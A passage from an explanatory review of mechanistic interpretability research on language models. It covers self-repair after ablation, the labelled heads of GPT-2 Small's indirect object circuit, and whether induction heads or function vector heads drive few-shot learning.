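| Negative heads | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Backup heads | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Ablating the name movers raises the negative heads' contribution by 1.0 and the backup heads' by 1.5, so the negative heads account for 1.0/2.5, or 40%, of the self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. Components that do worse after the ablation reduce the sum in the denominator, so the shares of those that compensate can add up to more than 100%.

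The two kinds of head compensate in opposite ways. Negative heads attend to a name because earlier heads predict it, so when nothing predicts "Mary" they attend to it less and suppress it less. Backup heads attend to "Mary" more when the name movers are removed, and they copy it. McDougall and colleagues found this contrast in the weights. They used a name mover's output from copying a name as the query for each later head, with the same name as the key. This raised the negative heads' attention to the name and lowered the backup heads'.

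McDougall and colleagues then looked for the part of the name movers' output that lowers the backup heads' attention. They tested the part along the unembedding vector of the correct name, which directly raises that name's logit. They edited the queries of the later heads so that the output of the name movers and head 10.7 reached these heads either without this part or with only this part. Removing it made little difference for most backup heads, so these heads must respond to something else that the name movers write, which the researchers did not identify.

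### How self-repair distorts ablation scores

In the invented example, the name movers contribute 3.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, but removing them lowers it by only 0.5. Removing the backup heads alone lowers it by 0.3. A researcher who judged heads by ablation alone would therefore conclude that neither group matters much. But removing both groups reduces the logit difference by 2.3, almost three times the 0.8 total of the separate reductions.

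The real model shows the same pattern. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an average logit difference of 2.57 on their version of the task. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, but removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Wang and colleagues were able to label the name movers despite self-repair because they found them by path patching to the logits, which freezes every other head and so prevents later heads from compensating. Ordinary ablation lets later heads compensate, which can affect any label based on it.

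### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

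For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the logit of the top answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop would be expected to be at least that large, since later layers also lose the removed layer's input. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the attention and MLP compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

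McGrath and colleagues separate these two responses with a toy model with output y = x + f, where x is the component to be removed and f is what a later component adds. Suppose x is normally 2.

- With erasure, f is always −x. The output is 2 − 2 = 0 before the removal and 0 + 0 = 0 after it.
- With self-repair in a narrow sense, f is 0 while x is present and 2 when x is missing. The output is 2 both before and after.

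Removing x changes nothing in either case, so the output alone is not enough to tell whether a backup exists. The negative heads in GPT-2 Small perform a partial form of erasure, and the backup heads are closer to the second case. In Chinchilla, the balance between the two cases shifts with depth. When researchers removed attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less than before.

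Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads instead of whole layers, and used general training text instead of a narrow task. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, typically on a million tokens. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

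If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many later heads showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely. For a single head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of this has nothing to do with other heads or neurons. LayerNorm, the normalisation step before the unembedding, divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Components often write in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If no other component changes, the logit changes by

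(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. This drop is almost two fifths smaller than the head's direct effect, although no other component has taken over the head's function. In Pythia 1B, self-repair occurs even for heads in the last layer, which have no heads or MLP layers after them.

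Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This figure is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect, and it counts values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. The paper also sometimes gives the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Neurons account for another part, but Rushing and Nanda do not give a total for them. They removed a late head in each of four models and looked at neurons in the final MLP layer. In Llama 7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Many of the most active neurons had been opposing the head and opposed it less after it was removed. A total would be misleading because many other neurons also shift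 slightly in both directions, and these shifts partly cancel out. Different neurons compensate on different tokens. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring how much a component matters. A few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out when ablation understates their effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing LayerNorm or using path patching, and avoiding zero ablation, which reduces the norm of the residual stream the most.

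### Dropout is not necessary

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which trains a model to work when parts are missing. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and say this disproves the hypothesis. Self-repair also appears in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

These results show that self-repair does not generally require dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 Small, but testing that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it. As an alternative explanation, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

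### Reserve heads or ordinary name movers

The backup heads are much less puzzling if they do ordinary work on other text. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, these heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. Both groups may therefore respond to the same signal that a name is needed, with the earlier heads usually cancelling it before the later ones read it.

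A tentative explanation for this is what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer receives a draft of the prediction and corrects the remaining errors. They do not say how often the backup heads move names in ordinary text. They note that induction heads and previous token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

Gong and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of a dormant backup. They score each head by how much more its removal changes the model's output once the name movers are gone. The resulting ranking got 0.941 on a scale where 1 means that every known backup head ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based on the intact model got 0.665.

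The 0.941 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight known backups with a similar experiment. A score based on the growth in each head's direct effect, which is closer to the original method, was even higher, at 0.971. The control experiment is stronger evidence. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the score fell to 0.40. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Freezing LayerNorm made the signal clearer, so rescaling does not explain it.

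Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation of self-repair unlikely, but Ahmad and his co-authors propose one. In four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they took one or two neurons that strongly influence whether the model judges a statement true or false. They varied the neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component, such as a neuron, supported the model's answer. If a component were a switch, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Most of the contributions instead followed a straight line,

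E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the component's contribution at neutral and γ is its slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these it was negative, meaning that the component contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. In the GPT-2 Small naming circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, all with negative slopes. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the chat models. Part of the gap from the earlier 30% may come from the measure, since they compared the logits of two sets of answers, and rescaling changes a difference between logits less than it changes one large logit.

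A straight line rules out a sudden switch, at least within the range tested, but the head could still be a dormant backup. A head whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose slope is −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is neutral, as one would expect of a dormant backup. A head with an own contribution of −0.2 and a slope of −0.8 goes from −1.0 to −0.2, like a negative head that has less to suppress. Both count as counterweights, and only their contributions in the intact model distinguish them.

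## The other heads of the indirect object circuit

### An algorithm in three steps

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit solves the naming task by finding the names, removing any that occurs more than once, and outputting the one that remains. In their account, duplicate token heads detect the repetition, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name.

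This account combines three separate claims: these heads matter for the task, their labels are right, and together they carry out the published algorithm. A head can matter even if its label is wrong, and correctly labelled heads can together carry out a different algorithm.

Success at the task also does not reveal which algorithm a model uses. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models on a symbolic version of the task, and a model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. A one-layer model cannot pass information along a chain of heads the way GPT-2 Small is thought to. GPT-2 Small may still use the published algorithm, but showing that it does requires evidence from its internal computations.

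### Which name, and where it stood

The four S-inhibition heads attend from the last token to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' input to the name movers' queries with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This supports the label but does not show how the name movers receive the information about what to avoid.

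There are two obvious ways to encode it. A token signal would carry the name itself, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal would carry the place of the first "John", so that they avoid that place whichever name is there. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues altered their sentences in three ways:

- Putting random names in the same places keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant.
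- Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal.
- Repeating the other name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave", inverts both signals.

They combined these changes to get six versions, then ran the model on the original sentences, replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on each version. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

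| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers with an average error of about 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted signal. Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", but inverting the token signal alone does not.

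The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John" directly, so they must get its position from other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position signal there lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect. In this circuit, then, the useful output of a duplicate token head is mostly the position of the name's earlier occurrence, which is not part of the label.

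The label describes the heads' attention better than their output. On random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. Head 0.10 spreads its attention more widely, and in ordinary text it attends only to nearby copies.

Other researchers now use the two signals as a known answer for testing interpretability methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, treats them as two variables that a method must locate in the four S-inhibition heads.

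### The same heads in a task about colours

The words "name" and "S" in these labels come from the original task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the heads do similar work on a second task. GPT-2 Small did poorly on that task, so they used GPT-2 Medium and began by finding a version of the indirect object circuit in it.

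In the second task, the prompt gives a worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching and kept the top 2% of heads for each task. This gave 32 heads in total, 25 of which (78%) were in both circuits. Most of the heads that copied names also copied colours, so "mover head" is a better label than "name mover head". The duplicate token and induction heads also kept their role, registering that "pencil" had occurred before. In the naming task the model rules out the repeated name, but in the colour task the repetition helps it find the answer.

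The inhibition heads are among the seven heads that the circuits do not share. In the colour task, three other heads, which the researchers call content gatherers, attend to "pencil" and "color" in the question and direct the movers to the right colour. Blocking their attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as guessing randomly among three colours. Blocking the attention of randomly chosen heads to the question left accuracy at 49.9%. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and replacing their output improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

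Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the naming circuit.

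The 93.7% shows that the inhibition heads can steer the movers away from colours as well as names. This widens the label from "S-inhibition" to "inhibition", although these heads do not normally help in the colour task. The result does not mean that the model could solve the task with these heads on its own, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend.

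### A narrow channel between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small affect name mover 9.9. They used singular value decomposition to split each inhibition head's OV matrix into a sum of 64 simpler matrices, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. They then measured how strongly head 9.9's QK matrix responds to each direction.

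In each inhibition head, one or two parts stood out. The strongest part of head 8.6 was five standard deviations above the average. Inhibition was measured as head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the strongest part from a single head usually reduced inhibition by 7% to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

The researchers also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a vector along one of these directions. Scaling the vector one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made the head avoid the second. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names, so this is direct evidence for a position signal that works without a token signal. They found a similar two-dimensional channel from duplicate token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads. *Sparse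 Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also reports that low-dimensional signals between heads affect GPT-2's performance on the naming task.

Makelov and colleagues used the naming task to argue that patching a few directions can give misleading results. In response, Merullo and colleagues patched the channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference but reversed the model's choice of name in only 35% of cases. A baseline from Makelov and colleagues scored −8% and 0% on the same two measures. The channel therefore carries much of the information about which name to avoid, but probably not all of it.

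*Talking Heads* also has evidence from ordinary text, where the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. For instance, they attend from a comma to items already listed. Merullo and colleagues built a task around this. The prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model must name the missing one. The heads attended to the repeated objects.

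With more than two objects, one direction could steer head 9.9 only to the first or last. A combination of three directions could select each object, but this began to fail at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, choosing the signal to match the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%, but as in the colour task, the experimenters supplied information that the model had failed to use. The activity in ordinary lists is better evidence that "inhibition" describes something these heads do on their own.

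### Position relative to "and"

Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal encodes, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Adding text at the start of the sentence hardly changed the logit difference (3.57, compared with 3.56), so the signal does not encode absolute position.

The test sentences could not show which of several possible signals carries the position of the repeated name. Only two names come before the repetition, so *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) can treat the position as a yes-or-no variable, whether the repeated name came first. All 15 templates also join the two names with "and", so the first name always comes before "and" and the second always comes after it.

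In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to attention layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction has one clear meaning. The researchers removed the directions one at a time and found three that clearly affected the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared directly before or after "and".

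The researchers then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the output of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from sentences that had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name. The first mention of the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where removing the output altogether counts as zero. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

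The first result is strong evidence that the signal is not the distance between the two mentions. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the whole signal is the position relative to "and", which is doubtful because 43% remained without "and". Part of the loss could also come from "alongside" being a less common way to join two names.

A signal that only distinguishes "before 'and'" from "after 'and'" also seems insufficient to select one item from a longer list, as in *Talking Heads*. The word "and" may be one of several cues to an item's place in a list, but neither paper tests this.

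### When both names occur twice

If both names occur twice, the published algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. This confirms that repetition matters, but the algorithm does not explain why "Mary" still had the higher probability in more than three quarters of cases.

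*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) studied this in more detail. They generated 200 prompts in which the correct name occurs twice and 200 in which it occurs three times, and ran both the full model and the original circuit on them.

| Logit difference | Correct name once | Correct name twice | Correct name three times |
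|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit with added connections | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues say that the model prefers the correct name about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. They seem to have calculated this figure by converting the average logit difference into a probability rather than by counting correct answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 23.4% error rate in the earlier test.

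The original circuit outperformed the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to how researchers test circuits, and call it "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject, "John". Once every path outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the only remaining path into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John", so the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and this leads it to the correct answer, "Mary".

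In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and inhibition head 8.6 respond about equally to the two repeated names, but inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still strongly favour the second "John". This may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the repeated "Mary" to bring the circuit closer to the model's behaviour. This took 10 extra connections for two mentions and 20 for three, and brought the circuit's logit difference to within about a quarter of the model's. All 26 heads stayed in the circuit, partly because the researchers added to the old circuit rather than starting afresh, but they also ran path patching over the whole model and found no important new heads.

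This supports the claim that the heads matter beyond the original templates, and it mostly supports their labels. It counts against the algorithm, because something other than repetition must determine which of two repeated names the model predicts. Nainani and colleagues explain this only partly. The model does better when the correct name comes first, and previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first. They identified this head as a likely decision point from its direct effects and attention, and left a fuller study to later work.

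An informal test from August 2026 repeated the correct name in a less prominent position. It compared sentences such as "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions containing "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, accuracy was 94.5% with "Mary Park" and 95.4% with "Cedar Park", a difference of about one sentence. The repeated name lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average. Yet the duplicate token heads attended from the "Mary" in "Mary Park" to the earlier "Mary" with a weight of about 0.55, compared with almost zero from "Cedar". The inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", although two of them shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary".

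This evidence is only suggestive. The author did no patching and asked readers to correct any misunderstanding of the original paper. The pairs reuse 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, so there are fewer than 128 independent cases. The model may also treat a name inside a place name differently from a person's name. The attention weights fit the label "duplicate token head" but do not show what these heads wrote or whether later heads used it.

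Even so, the test and the work of Nainani and colleagues both indicate that detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it. Neither explains why the inhibition heads attend more to one repeated name than to another. Wang and colleagues had already listed these heads' attention patterns among the things they did not understand.

### Mistakes and multiple mechanisms

The circuit also does better than the model on the standard naming sentences. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two separately on sentences GPT-2 Small gets right and on those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the original circuit chose the same name as the model in 99.5% of the cases the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit must have been correct in the other 84.8%. The gap remained when the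 researchers compared right and wrong answers for which the model was similarly close to a tie.

Much of the missing information comes from heads that the circuit leaves out, either entirely or at the relevant token positions. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit, then tested it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the full model got wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one example, the restored heads changed the queries of the inhibition heads and name movers, and the circuit then chose "Courtney" over "Sara", as the full model did.

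The labels could still be right, because the labelled heads can perform their usual functions on input that leads to a wrong answer. But the circuit follows the published algorithm more closely than the model does, so the circuit's accuracy is poor evidence that the model follows the algorithm.

Even when a model answers correctly, it may use more than one mechanism. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces each prompt separately to find the signals that make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits form distinct groups that depend heavily on the order of the names. The heads receive different signals in different groups, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the correct name. When they translated the task, they found that models reuse components across languages, but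 the signals between those components often differ. A head's label can therefore remain accurate even when the algorithm around it changes.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates trigger different circuits, including in the naming task. This seems to conflict with Nainani and colleagues' finding that all the heads were reused. But they started from the known circuit, and methods that build a new circuit for each prompt or template are more likely to find differences.

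Which heads seem to matter also depends on the comparison sentences. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the naming circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, but finds that the induction heads stand out only because Wang and colleagues compared their sentences with ones containing three different names. In that comparison, induction head 5.5 ranks second among all heads. If tokens were replaced symmetrically instead, a standard measure of indirect effects would place none of the four induction heads in the top 26.

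## Induction heads and few-shot learning

The label "induction head" is older than the naming circuit and comes from a simple behaviour. After a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head promotes "Dursley" as the next word when "Mrs" appears again.

Many researchers also take the label to mean that induction heads are the mechanism of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The description of the heads' behaviour has held up well, but later work has revised this claim about their purpose.

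### Matching and copying

An induction head depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer. In the Dursley example (treating each word as one token), the two work together in three steps:

1. At "Dursley", the previous token head attends one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the later "Mrs", the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its keys depend on what the previous token head wrote, so the best match is the position that came after "Mrs", which is "Dursley".
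3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues used the weights of two-layer models without MLP layers to work out how induction heads operate. A one-layer model can't have an induction head, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

Reading the circuit from the weights is much harder in a large model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't guess the next one from its knowledge of language.

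A definition based on behaviour can cover more than one circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second circuit, in which the earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

The usual induction score, from TransformerLens, measures prefix matching. For a sequence of s random tokens followed by a repeat of the same tokens, it is

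score = (1 / (s − 1)) Σᵢ A(s+i, i+1)

where A(s+i, i+1) is the attention weight from the i-th token of the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence, and i runs from 1 to s − 1. Take the sequence "lamp seven green fish lamp seven green", where s is 4, and suppose a head has these invented weights:

| Current token | Token the head should attend to | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Second "lamp" | First "seven" | 0.9 |
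| Second "seven" | First "green" | 0.8 |
| Second "green" | "fish" | 0.7 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score 0.17 here, and about 0.01 on a 50-token sequence repeated once.

The score measures attention but not copying, so an anti-induction head, which attends to the right token and then lowers that token's logit, can score as high as a head that raises it.

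### The evidence from training and small models

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure in-context learning. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to complete a new one. The other compares how well the model predicts tokens early and late in ordinary text. They chose the second because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher happens to pick. Their measure, with the sign that makes higher values better, is

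L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L₅₀ is the average loss at the 50th token of a text and L₅₀₀ the average loss at the 500th. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4, which means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on.

In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither happened in one-layer models. The change also showed up in individual predictions. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" when it had appeared earlier, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after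 "Mrs".

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that something more general could cause both, such as the model learning to combine heads from different layers. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the preceding token's key into the current token's key, which makes a separate previous token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better evidence, but it shows only that the ability to form induction heads is enough for a large improvement. It doesn't show that large models improve in the same way.

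The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. The researchers considered the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, and they did not run it on their largest models, which have up to 13 billion parameters.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes induction heads that do something more abstract. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model meets the definition on random tokens, but when the same sentence appears in English, French and German, it also attends to the earlier translation of the word that comes next. Another works on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on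 earlier lines of the right category. Heads like these could plausibly help with few-shot tasks, but they are a few chosen examples, and attention patterns can't show whether the model's performance depends on them.

Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small models without MLP layers, but only medium and correlational for large ones. They assumed, however, that the token-loss difference correlates with few-shot ability on average. One of their own results should have raised doubts about this, since the difference was about 0.4 at every model size, even though larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks.

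### Function vector heads

A rival explanation of few-shot learning came from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They searched for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. Suppose the prompt is "hot: cold, big: small, early:" and the right answer is "late". For each head, the method has three steps:

1. Average the head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for the task, here finding opposites.
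2. Run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold, early:", and record the probability of "late".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "late" rises.

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on this prompt. Its function vector score is the average over many prompts and tasks. The head's average output comes from other prompts, so it can't contain the answer to this question. A head with a high score must therefore supply something about the task.

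Todd and colleagues made a function vector for each task by summing the average outputs of the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of the 448 heads. They added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts that gave no useful examples. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

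| | No examples | No examples, with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly with ten good examples, so they show how much of its few-shot ability the vector can restore. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

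The function vector heads of GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would. But some of them don't show the induction pattern on other repeated text, so the two labels don't describe exactly the same heads. The insertion experiments also don't show whether a model relies on these heads when given a normal few-shot prompt.

### Ablating both kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads directly. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four from the GPT-2 family and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, measured on 1,000 random 50-token sequences and their repeats, and a function vector score. In each model, they treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and function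 vector heads, respectively.

The two sets hardly overlap. In seven of the models, no head is in both, and in the other five the overlap is between 5% and 15%. Function vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores are related. In most models, the function vector heads average around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the induction heads rank about as high on function vector score.

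To see which heads few-shot learning depends on, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads, starting with those that scored highest. They tested each model on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function vector heads. Each prompt had ten examples and one new question. Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Still, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, which seems to support the older view.

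They suspected that this damage came from heads with high scores on both measures. In a second experiment, which they call ablation with exclusion, they ablated the heads with the highest induction scores but spared any in the top 2% by function vector score, and did the reverse for function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

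Exclusion makes such a difference because the heads ranked highest for induction can include function vector heads. Suppose, for example, that a model has 1,000 heads, 20 of which are function vector heads, and none of the 20 is among the top 20 for induction. If half of them are among the top 100 for induction, an experimenter who ablates those 100 heads also removes 10 of the 20 function vector heads. Accuracy drops, and the experimenter blames the induction heads. With exclusion, the experimenter leaves these 10 in place and removes the next 10 on the induction list instead. If accuracy then hardly drops, the 90 other induction heads can't have caused the earlier drop. The overlap grows as the experimenter removes more heads, which probably explains why the two kinds of ablation had increasingly similar effects in the first experiment.

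The result is good evidence that strong induction heads aren't enough to make a large model good at few-shot tasks, but weaker evidence that induction plays no part. When a head scores highly on both measures, exclusion attributes its whole contribution to function vectors, even if that contribution depends on the head's induction behaviour. The reverse experiment spares only the heads with the top 2% of induction scores, so the function vector heads it removes can still have higher induction scores than most other heads.

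Yin and Steinhardt's selection method also favored the function vector heads. The function vector score is higher for heads that help with few-shot prompts, and the test also uses few-shot prompts, although for different tasks. The induction score uses random tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that the function vector heads did more for few-shot accuracy, but that doesn't explain why the remaining induction heads did so little.

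The difference between the two kinds of head also depends on model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt could not explain this trend by the strength of the heads, because function vector scores do not rise consistently with model size.

### Two measures of in-context learning

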